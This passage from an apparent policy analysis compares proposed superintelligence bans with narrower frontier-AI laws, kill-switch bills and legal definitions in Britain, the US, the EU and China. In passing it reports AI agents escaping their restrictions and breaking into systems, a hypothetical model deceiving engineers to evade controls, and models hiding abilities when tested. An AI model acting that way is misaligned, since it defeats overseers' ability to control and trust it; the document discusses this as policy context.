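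Starting the halt would require little certification, because both laws would be public. Officials would still have to decide whether an American statute and a Chinese one, written for very different legal systems, had substantially the same form. The two governments could avoid that dispute by agreeing on a text beforehand, but that would be close to negotiating a treaty.

Under the simple clause, a president who opposed the halt could tell the Secretary never to certify anything. The panel removes some of that power, but its members would face pressure from both sides. American companies would gain from any finding that China had cheated, so they would no doubt bring the panel whatever evidence they could find. Supporters of the halt would want the panel to ignore small violations, since a single finding could release every American developer from the halt.

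The harder problem is getting evidence. An American law can let inspectors into data centres in Virginia, but not in China. Satellites can show that a large data centre exists and roughly how much power it uses, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The result may therefore depend on whether the law requires proof of a violation or proof of compliance. Paragraph (4) continues the halt unless the panel finds a violation, so a well-hidden project would not end it. If the clause instead required proof that China was complying, the halt would probably lapse at the first report. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls a coordinated pause "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". No domestic statute can supply the inspections that would make it simpler, so a legislature that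 insists on strong proof before it acts would have to wait for a treaty.

The clause also does not ensure that either country will enact it. It removes most of the disadvantage of going first, because the first country's developers could keep training until the second country acted. But this also means that the first country's vote would do little to slow anyone down, and both legislatures could wait for years, each saying it was ready whenever the other was. Only the measures in paragraph (2) would operate during the wait. Even if both countries acted, other countries would not be bound, and Scher and colleagues estimate that one of them might catch up within a couple of years.

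Paragraph (2) leaves the ban on superintelligence itself unconditional, as Leahy and Alfour do. If nobody could control such a system, lifting the ban in response to a Chinese project would only add a second source of the same danger. A legislator who would make this ban conditional as well must think there is a fair chance of controlling superintelligence, or that an American disaster would be no worse than a Chinese one.

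## The case for regulating frontier AI without a ban

A country can adopt registers, tests and incident reports without a ban, and many legislators would not go further. They want binding rules tied to things officials can observe now, such as the size of a training run, a test result or an accident. The Alliance for Secure AI, an American campaign group, favours this approach. The British government has refused to support Sobel's bill but has explored narrower measures.

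### What a narrower law offers

The most obvious advantage of laws that regulate frontier AI without banning it is that they can pass. California, New York and the European Union already have them, while neither ban has much chance of becoming law soon.

Mistakes also do less harm under regulation than under a ban. If a legislature sets the threshold too low, a testing duty puts some harmless models through needless tests, while a ban makes useful research a crime. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would allow regular correction. The Secretary of Energy would test advanced systems, recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days and update the advice at least once a year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

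In practice, correction can be slow. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 but could not use it to fine makers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

Narrower laws also avoid restricting useful AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, cites estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The committee thinks this growth depends on public trust, which in turn depends on managing the risks. But much of the growth could come from systems well short of superintelligence, so the estimates are a stronger argument against the American bill's precursor bans than against a ban on superintelligence alone.

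Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, told the House of Lords in June that "banning the technology is a really bad idea" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She warned that governments had done nothing about social media until the harm was done and people called for bans. She wanted a commission like the Warnock committee, which studied embryo research in the 1980s. That precedent is awkward for opponents of a ban, because the 1990 law that followed the committee's report created a licensing authority but also made it a crime to keep a human embryo growing in a laboratory for more than 14 days.

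### The British government's reasons

When Sobel introduced the ban on 8 September, the government said it was not the "right approach" but did not rule out narrower measures on national security, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI but is 'exploring' targeted action*. In 2024 the same Labour government had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. By June 2026 ministers preferred to regulate most AI at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd, then a technology minister, told the Lords that AI has a wide range of applications and that existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors.

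This is a sensible way to regulate an AI tool that checks prescriptions, but no sector regulator supervises a model while its developer is training it. Lord Watson, a Labour peer who supports ControlAI's campaign, made this objection in the same debate, citing Mythos.

In the autumn the government moved some way towards regulating developers. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) proposed examining how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and the risk that autonomous systems could evade human oversight.

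A week later the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and power stations. Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. The amendment could apply to a developer if, for example, an energy company used its model. Much would depend on secondary legislation, which is expected to follow, along with consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

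On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Reynolds feared that Britain would lose access to the most advanced models. Officials similarly worried that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, would lose the early access to American systems that it gets through voluntary cooperation. These objections apply to most narrower laws as well as to a ban.

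The evidence that regulation reduces Britain's access to AI models is weak. Smith cites research that found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no frontier AI law, so its 7% must come from other rules or from commercial decisions. The EU has one, and the four-point difference is a rough guide to how many more releases companies delay or withhold under stricter regulation.

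Britain can also lose access to frontier AI without passing any law. In a Commons debate in June, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah reminded MPs that the US government had recently withdrawn foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks voluntary access to models is a weakness, because a company can withdraw it. Its report of 18 November lists ten gaps in British law, including no legal right of access to models, insufficient controls on training and no power to halt deployment. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. But rules on sales would give Parliament little control over a model that a foreign developer keeps for itself.

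### Laws already passed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but no official can order a developer to stop training.

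An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers, before training a model, to have a way to shut it down and stop its training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its thresholds are similar to those in California's law, but it allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition. In both states, the governor accepted disclosure requirements but not the provisions that could have stopped a developer.

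The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold, which may be before training ends. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. It can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but only in the European market, so a company that keeps its model out of Europe can continue training it.

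China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, have no compute threshold. A company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. Much of the assessment concerns forbidden content, including political content. The measures exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public. They do not commit Chinese officials to stop a dangerous training run, though officials could no doubt find other ways to stop a company.

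### Pending bills and Sobel's amendment

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations take part in a testing programme at the US Department of Energy. On request, they would have to hand over a system's code, training data and weights (the numerical settings that training produces). A developer that refused could not release the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Because the bill bars release only for developers that refuse to take part, a company could still release a model that had failed every test.

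Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Developers would have to be able to cut off users and shut their systems down completely, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order them to limit a system's capabilities, suspend it or shut it down. A company that ignored an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill's supporters include the Alliance for Secure AI and ControlAI.

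Sobel proposed a British kill switch three months before introducing the ban. The amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), could give ministers the power to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. Ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Data-centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular drills. A minister who used the power would have to report to Parliament within seven days. If officials stepped in to enforce it, the High Court could cancel their requirements or order compensation.

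MPs debated the amendment on 16 June, but it has not become law. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that in September peers were still calling for such emergency powers.

| Law or proposal | Status | Threshold | Main duties | Can officials stop a training run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP; main duties above $500 million revenue | Published safety plan, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | No |
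| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar to California's | Published safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports | No; can restrict a model in the EU market |
| China, generative AI measures | In force since August 2023 | None; covers public services | Security assessment, registration of algorithms | Not under these rules |
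| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced September 2025; sent to committee | 10²⁶ FLOP | Federal testing, disclosure on request | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 2026 | $100 million of compute and $500 million revenue | Shutdown capability, incident reports, preserved records | Unclear; can shut down a system |
| Sobel's amendment | Debated June 2026; not law | None; depends on an emergency | Shutdown equipment and drills at data centres | Only by closing a data centre in an emergency |

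### A dangerous run under these laws

Suppose a large Californian developer is halfway through a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer uses an early version of the model for its own research, and the model is soon doing most of that work unsupervised.

Under California's law, the developer would have to follow its own published plan and cover the risk in its next summary to the state. If the system had deceived the engineers to get around their controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the developer would have 15 days to report it. The European Commission might already know about the run, but it couldn't withdraw a model that wasn't on the European market. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy could demand the weights, test the system and warn Congress, which would then have to pass another law.

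The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to stopping the project. Homeland Security could order the company to suspend a system that could cause catastrophic harm, and the early version doing the research is clearly already in operation. It is less clear whether an order could also end the training run, since the measures Lieu's office describes all concern a working model. A start-up with no revenue would generally fall outside the bill, even if investors had given it billions of dollars to build superintelligence.

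Sobel's amendment would probably not help if the developer were in Britain. It applies only if the AI system that causes the emergency is available to many people in the country or to essential services, and this system is still inside the company.

### What a halt could reuse

A government that later chose to halt development could keep much of this regulatory system. Developers must already determine whether their models exceed 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, so a new law could use the same thresholds for a prohibition. The American bill would pause work at the EU's threshold. California and the EU already have offices that receive incident reports, and the law could widen their remit to cover any sign that a system was automating AI research. It would need to drop the revenue limits, because a company can train a dangerous system before it sells anything.

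Emergency powers would be the most useful part. To close a data centre quickly, a government would need working equipment and staff who had practised, and Sobel's amendment would require both. According to Martin (2026) in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, Britain has also proposed powers to keep a risky supplier's products out of critical sectors, adapted from those it used against the Chinese firm Huawei. Ministers could use such powers to remove an AI product from power stations, but not to stop its maker from training a new model.

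None of these laws requires permission before a training run starts or forbids automated AI research. They rely mainly on developers to disclose how much compute they use. No official keeps an independent record of who holds the chips, so regulators might never detect a run that a developer concealed. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would begin to fill two of these gaps by requiring recommendations on licences and on monitoring AI hardware. It would also require options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. All of these would remain advice until Congress acted on them.

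### The federal draft on state laws

The American state laws may not last. On 4 June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would prohibit states from passing laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development", Rozen (2026) reported in *US House lawmakers release draft bill to regulate AI*. The bill would still let states regulate how people use AI. Obernolte wanted comments on the draft before introducing it.

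Congress had not enacted the draft by 3 August. On that date the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list by the law firm Steptoe, listed only one enacted law, against non-consensual sexual images. An earlier attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year bar on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

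A bar like the one in the draft would threaten the developer duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and would prevent any state from banning superintelligence. People who want national restraint could still accept it if Congress replaced the state laws with stronger federal ones, since a developer can leave California far more easily than the United States. Without federal replacements, the country would lose most of its binding duties on frontier training.

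### Whether testing can stop anyone

Supporters of a ban reply that a developer can publish its plans, share its test results, report every accident and still carry on developing its systems. In October, Narayan himself asked AI companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but this was only a request and covered only release. Lord Watson told the Lords that "we cannot afford to rely on private companies doing the right thing".

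This is a fair criticism of most of the laws in the table, but it does not show that a ban is necessary. A legislature could give officials the power to stop a particular training run without outlawing superintelligence. Lieu and Moran's bill goes part of the way toward this. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the government to have strong legal powers to direct a fast response to an AI emergency.

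The remaining disagreement is over who must produce evidence, and how soon. With an emergency power, officials have to discover the danger and justify an order before the harm is done. OpenAI was slow to notice that its agents had escaped, and a regulator that depended on the company's reports would have learned of it later still. Licensing shifts the burden of producing evidence to the developer. Under a ban, prosecutors have to show that a project falls within the prohibition, but not that it is dangerous.

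The case for narrower law therefore depends on having enough time to respond between a clear warning and a disaster. Testing first makes sense to a legislator who expects superintelligence to be decades away, or who expects smaller accidents to come first and give Congress time to act. If AI research speeds up as sharply as Scher and colleagues fear, the interval might be a few months, less than the 360 days the Secretary of Energy would have to write the first recommendations. But a ban that cannot pass would not stop anyone from building superintelligence either, which may be why ControlAI supports kill switches in both countries while it campaigns for stronger measures.

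## The case against national restraint

Some opponents of a ban would also reject a pause, a licensing requirement or any other binding limit on how capable a country's AI may become. They think a country gains more than it risks by building the most capable AI it can. The Trump administration, some think tanks and some libertarian writers hold this view, though their reasons differ.

### The Trump administration's position

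On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. In Ireland the next day, Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of "things that won't happen", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He also called the existential threat a "hoax" and said the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

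On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He compared people who warn about AI to those who had warned about global warming, but also said "we have to be careful" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*).

In the same speech Trump announced that US government documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026). When he said "whoever wins superintelligence wins", he probably meant AI in general, since in Roll Call's transcription he first says "whoever wins AI" and then switches to the new term. The line is therefore poor evidence that he wants a machine that outthinks people at everything. But anyone who adopts his vocabulary will hear a ban on superintelligence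 as a ban on AI itself.

Trump's tone softened in November, when he told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails and was open to working on them with Democrats, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He did not say which guardrails, and Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) calls the level of safeguards he would accept unclear.

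On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said it had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. News outlets reported his next sentence differently. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) says he opposes "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) gives the word as "globalist". The difference matters because someone who opposes only globalist regulation could still sign a strong American law. Both outlets report that he then rejected anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, which rules out a ban on either reading.

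Trump refuses to limit how capable American AI becomes, but his administration still uses a good deal of power over AI companies. Days before the Shenzhen speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop China from using American chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. According to Roytburg, the administration also stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

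### The value of a lead

The usual argument against national restraint is that the country with the best AI would gain an advantage in almost everything a state does, including fighting wars, running factories and doing research. If AI also speeds up AI research, the leader's systems would help build their successors and the lead would grow. A country that paused for a year might then end up much more than a year behind.

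In June, David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House "AI czar", estimated that the US led China in AI by six to nine months and warned that it could lose that lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). If Sacks is right, even a short pause could put China ahead.

Trump has added that winning would help to address the risks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). A reasonable version of this claim is that a country well ahead can pause to test a worrying system without being overtaken, and has more influence over any international rules. But a lead gives a country time for safety work only if it is willing to give up some of that lead. If it keeps going at full speed, it reaches the dangerous systems sooner and has no more time to make them safe.

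The argument also holds only if the winner can control what it builds. In September, Sacks said that safety was up to the developers and that the fears were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. But Sanders told reporters that if the developers' own leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

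Researchers can test part of this premise by giving models opportunities to evade their restrictions. If today's models escape, as OpenAI's did in July, that is a good reason to doubt that the company could contain stronger ones. Good behavior is less informative, because a much more capable system might behave differently, particularly if it can tell that it is being tested.

Historical precedents do not suggest that a lead of a few months in AI would be permanent. Trump told the UN that AI would be bigger than the industrial revolution. Britain led that revolution and was the dominant industrial power for decades, but by 1900 the United States and Germany each made more steel. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years.

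AI might differ from steel because AI systems can help design better AI systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were getting better at clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason. This supports the idea that a small lead could grow, but it also makes superintelligence look closer, which weakens the argument against a ban that the danger is remote. Anyone who thinks a nine-month lead could determine the course of the century also needs a good reason to believe that people will control such powerful systems.

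### Whether China would stop

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, opposes the ban. Its president, Daniel Castro, says China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does" (ITIF, 2026). He is probably right. More than 20 mostly European leaders called for binding safety measures before the UN meeting, but neither China nor the United States joined them. Two days after his UN speech, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" in his talks with President Xi Jinping, and that this was also China's position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

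Trump goes further and says that China has no such restrictions. Chinese companies have needed security assessments for many public AI services since 2023, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, notes that China pursues its own form of AI governance. But China's generative AI rules do not limit how capable a model may become, so an American company under a ban would still be at a disadvantage.

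China's behaviour during a race does not establish whether it would accept a *mutual* ban. An American president could find out by proposing one. Roll Call reported that Sanders, whose bill would require the government to seek such agreements, urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, wants a more modest deal on inspections and safety standards. If Trump made either offer and Xi refused, opponents of a ban would have much better evidence for their case than they have now.

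The administration also bases its export rules on the assumption that the United States can slow China down. The United States could keep those rules if it banned superintelligence at home, so a ban would not necessarily let Chinese developers go at full speed.

### Medicine, science and productivity

Castro's other main objection, which doesn't depend on competition with other countries, is that a ban would give up many of the benefits of more capable AI because of predictions about what AI might become. He says these benefits could include faster medical breakthroughs and scientific research, higher productivity and lower costs for American families. He wants Congress to give more support to safety research, testing and security work, which would continue alongside the development of more capable systems.

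This is a serious objection because delay can kill people. Suppose, for illustration, that new treatments would save a million lives a year and a ban delayed them by ten years. Ten million people would die as a result, or about one in 800 of the people alive today. To save more of the people now alive than the delay killed, the ban would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by more than one in 800.

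Many people who fear superintelligence think the chance of extinction is far higher than that. But the calculation depends on how much a ban would *reduce* the chance, and Castro again relies on China, saying an American ban would do "nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". If China would build the same system anyway, Americans would die waiting for treatment and little would be gained. But "nothing" is too strong if American companies are ahead, because stopping them would at least delay the first dangerous system until a rival caught up. Opponents of a ban who claim a larger American lead are therefore implying a longer delay.

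Castro also treats the two sides' predictions unequally when he says that AI's benefits are already tangible while many of the most dire risks remain speculative. A ban on future systems would mainly give up future benefits, which are also predictions. The fair comparison is between the further benefits and the further risks, and people can reasonably disagree about both. The risks also seem less speculative if they include accidents short of extinction, such as the disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic that Sanders mentioned.

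The sponsors reply that a country can keep useful AI. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an example of useful AI that is clearly not superintelligence. It cannot write software or plan a cyberattack, but it won two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

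Beneficial and dangerous uses are harder to separate in general-purpose systems. A model that can plan experiments, write code and interpret the results could use those skills to find a new drug or to build a stronger AI. If a legislature bans every model capable of building stronger AI, it may also ban the best research assistant for finding drugs. The summary by Sanders and Casar goes further, defining superintelligence to include AI that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which a hospital might well want.

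To test how far the skills can be separated, developers could train two similar models, keep material on AI research and cyberattacks out of one model's training data, and compare how well both models do in biology and medicine. If the restricted model did about as well, Castro's argument would be much weaker. If it did much worse, supporters of a ban would have to accept giving up more of AI's benefits in those fields.

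Scientists have paused work on a promising technology before without losing its benefits. In 1974 leading American biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year they agreed on conditions for resuming most of them, and by 1978 researchers had used the technique to make human insulin. That pause was voluntary, short and limited to certain experiments, so it is a better precedent for the temporary pause in the American bill than for the permanent ban.

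### Punishing what AI might do

Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, objects that the American bill appears to ban systems for what they could do. The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, so a company could commit a crime by building a system that has never hurt anyone and might never do so. Because the bill also forbids possessing such a system, it could even apply to a university team that keeps a deceptive model to study it.

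Unusually, this argument does not depend on China. Even if every country passed the same law, the law would punish people for a risk that might not materialise. The objection is especially strong if, as Schlangen believes, the bill covers models already in daily use, because millions of people would then have evidence that a forbidden system can be harmless.

Supporters can reply that criminal law often prohibits conduct before anyone is hurt. Drunk driving is a crime even on an empty road, and private individuals may not build an atomic bomb, even for peaceful purposes. Legislators accept such laws when the possible harm is grave and punishing it afterward would do little good. If the people who fear superintelligence are right, it fits that description well, because no court could undo a permanent loss of human control.

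The reply works better for superintelligence itself than for a long list of precursors. Police know roughly how often drunk drivers crash, but there is so little experience with models that can deceive people that any estimate of how often one leads to a superintelligence would be largely guesswork. Researchers can study what such models do and how well developers contain them, but no experiment can settle how large a risk justifies prison before any harm occurs. Someone who gives great weight to individual liberty might want strong evidence even when the danger is extreme.

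Critics also object to how the ban would be enforced. Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*, highlights the new Cabinet-level agency, which would "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". On 1 and 2 September, just before Sanders announced the bill, all G20 members endorsed principles that advise against new regulators solely for AI, according to Forkast. Kratsios, who co-hosted the meeting, said policymakers should not treat every emerging technology as a "first-of-a-kind policy problem". The G20 would have governments apply their existing rules for each sector.

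As in Britain, that approach would leave a model unsupervised during training. But a ban does not need a new department, since ControlAI's draft relies on the Home Secretary. The Sanders and Casar bill needs one mainly because it also creates a system of charters and approvals.

A stronger objection to the department than its cost is that a president could abuse it. Trump has already boasted of having "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, in a post that singled out Amodei. A president who controlled the charters could threaten to withhold one from any company that criticised the government. Supporters might answer that Trump has acted against Anthropic without such a law, and that a clear statute would give companies something to enforce in court. That answer depends on the statute being clear, and a phrase like "could lead to" would give officials wide discretion.

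## Whether a law can say what it forbids

A developer needs to know before it starts training whether the system it plans to build would be illegal, and neither bill makes that easy to determine. The British definition of superintelligence depends on whether a system could overpower the state, while the American one depends mainly on how the system compares with people.

Clause 3 of ControlAI's draft covers any AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Intelligence is not part of the test, so a system that proved theorems and wrote novels better than any person would be legal if it posed no such threat. Out-Law quotes almost identical words from the bill that Sobel introduced.

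The American definition seems to have narrowed. On 3 September Sanders and Casar published a summary that covered systems able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. They unveiled the text on 23 September, and according to Stan it defines a superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in *most* domains or tasks. Roll Call and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) also describe a system that exceeds human abilities. An AI that only matches human performance should therefore fall outside the definition, which partly answers the worry that hospitals would lose such systems.

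Both American versions add a second test, for systems able to disempower humanity. The summary's examples include "overthrowing or undermining" the US government, but a system could undermine a government without coming close to disempowering humanity.

### Testing Astra and Mythos

Axios reported that OpenAI's president said Astra could qualify as AGI. If that was right, the model roughly matched people across cognitive tasks and already met the definition in the sponsors' summary. An executive's praise for a new product is weak evidence of what it can do, though the remark would be awkward for OpenAI in court. Better evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Models have improved a great deal since.

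Under the later wording, a prosecutor would have to show that Astra beats people in most domains or tasks, and the answer depends on which people it is compared with. Suppose a court considers 100 tasks, and Astra beats the average adult on 80 of them, a typical professional on 55 and the best specialists on 20. Astra is a superintelligence by the first two standards but not by the third. The choice of tasks matters just as much. If the defence persuaded the court to add 30 tasks that Astra does badly, Astra would beat the professionals on only 55 of 130, fewer than half.

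The new Department of Artificial Intelligence could settle both questions by publishing a list of tasks and a human standard for each. A developer could then train its models to score just below the standard on enough tasks to avoid the ban.

Astra is much less likely to meet the disempowerment test. Even the OpenAI agents that escaped their restrictions in July came nowhere near disempowering humanity.

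The British definition also looks hard to meet, but the word "circumvent" could broaden it. Clause 3 does not require the system to act on its own, even though ControlAI's case for a ban concerns systems that nobody directs. A model that broke into British intelligence networks on a hacker's orders would arguably circumvent the intelligence services and damage national security. Anthropic's Mythos might then qualify, because it has reportedly broken into classified American systems. A defendant would reply that the definition lists four authorities joined by "and", so a superintelligence must be able to overcome all of them.

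On that narrower reading, the charge would be hard to prove in time. Officials can let a model attack a copy of a government network and count the machines it enters, but they can't safely test whether it could defeat the army. A capable model might also hide its abilities if it recognised the test. Complete proof might arrive only after the system had overcome the authorities who enforce the law.

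Clause 7 makes it an offence to engage in activities *designed* to develop a superintelligence, so prosecutors could bring a case before one exists. But a company that openly aims at superintelligence could say that it means an AI like a brilliant, obedient scientist, and that it never intended to build anything capable of defeating the police. Prosecutors would have to prove what the company expected the unbuilt system to be able to do.

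### Skills and traits that come earlier

Both bills try to deal with this problem by restricting abilities that are likely to appear before superintelligence and are easier to test. ControlAI's draft defines its four precursor skills as follows:

- *Cyberattack* is gaining unauthorised access to computer systems.
- *Manipulation* is persuading or deceiving people into acts that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm or endanger the public. Getting them to express an opinion does not count if human rights law protects the expression.
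- *Acquiring money* is obtaining funds, credit or income sufficient to pay for services, staff or other resources.
- *Developing high-risk technology* includes designing, making or buying chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or any weapons, vehicles or robots that can cause physical harm.

In each case the system must be able to act independently, meaning that people contribute little or only carry out its instructions. This excludes a tool that only helps a skilled hacker work faster, but the definitions are still broad. They could cover an AI agent that pays for services with income from a profitable online shop it runs, or one that designs a delivery van, since a van is a vehicle that can cause physical harm.

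The Home Secretary could write the detailed precautions so that such cases don't break the law. Clause 13 requires a statement to Parliament explaining how each precaution would reduce a particular danger and why the rules go no further than necessary, and a review at least every six months. But none of the four skills has legal effect until the Home Secretary specifies it in regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for that. The ban could be in force for months before its precursor rules took effect.

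The American bill names six precursors, characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Besides weapons design and deception, they include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the capacity to get round restrictions in order to hack into computers, according to Reason. According to Roll Call, they also include a system's capacity to modify its own functions.

Deception on its own is a poor sign of danger. Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, won partly by bluffing, yet few people would consider it a step towards superintelligence. A court might use the words "could lead to" to exclude Pluribus, or it might decide that Congress had settled the matter by putting deception on the list.

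The bills also treat existing models differently. ControlAI's draft restricts *improving* a precursor skill, so a company could keep using a model that already hacks well unless the Home Secretary intervened. The American bill would make it illegal to possess a model with a listed trait, even if nobody improved it.

### Whether the American list covers today's models

Reason's case that the bill outlaws current AI relies on the sponsors' press release, which attributes two of the listed traits to today's models. Reason concedes that lawyers could argue over whether a model "greatly" accelerates AI research. They could also argue over the word "automate", though Reason thinks it leaves no room for dispute. The bill refers to automating "the process" of research and development, so a developer could say that its model writes code and runs experiments while people still choose the questions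 and judge the results.

Developers have less room to dispute the hacking trait, particularly after the incidents of 2026. Prosecutors would still need test results or records of an actual break-in to prove that a particular model has the trait, since a press release is not proof. They could probably get this evidence for several frontier models.

Under the sponsors' September summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. This offers a reply to Reason, because a company could keep its model while making it safe. For this to work, the law would have to say clearly that possessing the model in the meantime is not a crime.

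Congress could also define the traits more narrowly. ControlAI's requirement that a system act independently would exclude many ordinary assistants, and requiring a minimum level of skill would exclude more. Neither change would exempt a model that can break into well-defended networks by itself, and supporters of the ban would not want such a model exempted.

### What a lab that improves coding would risk

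Clause 7 of ControlAI's draft counts activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Suppose a security firm trains a model to break into computer systems by itself, so that clients can find their weak points. The clients' permission would make the tests lawful, but the firm would still have deliberately improved the model's ability to break in without permission, and its good intentions would be no defence.

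Most AI labs have no such aim, so their main legal risk is the offence of recklessness in clause 8. The offence requires a substantial risk that the lab's activities could develop a superintelligence or help someone to develop one. The lab must also have either failed to give that risk due consideration or gone ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have.

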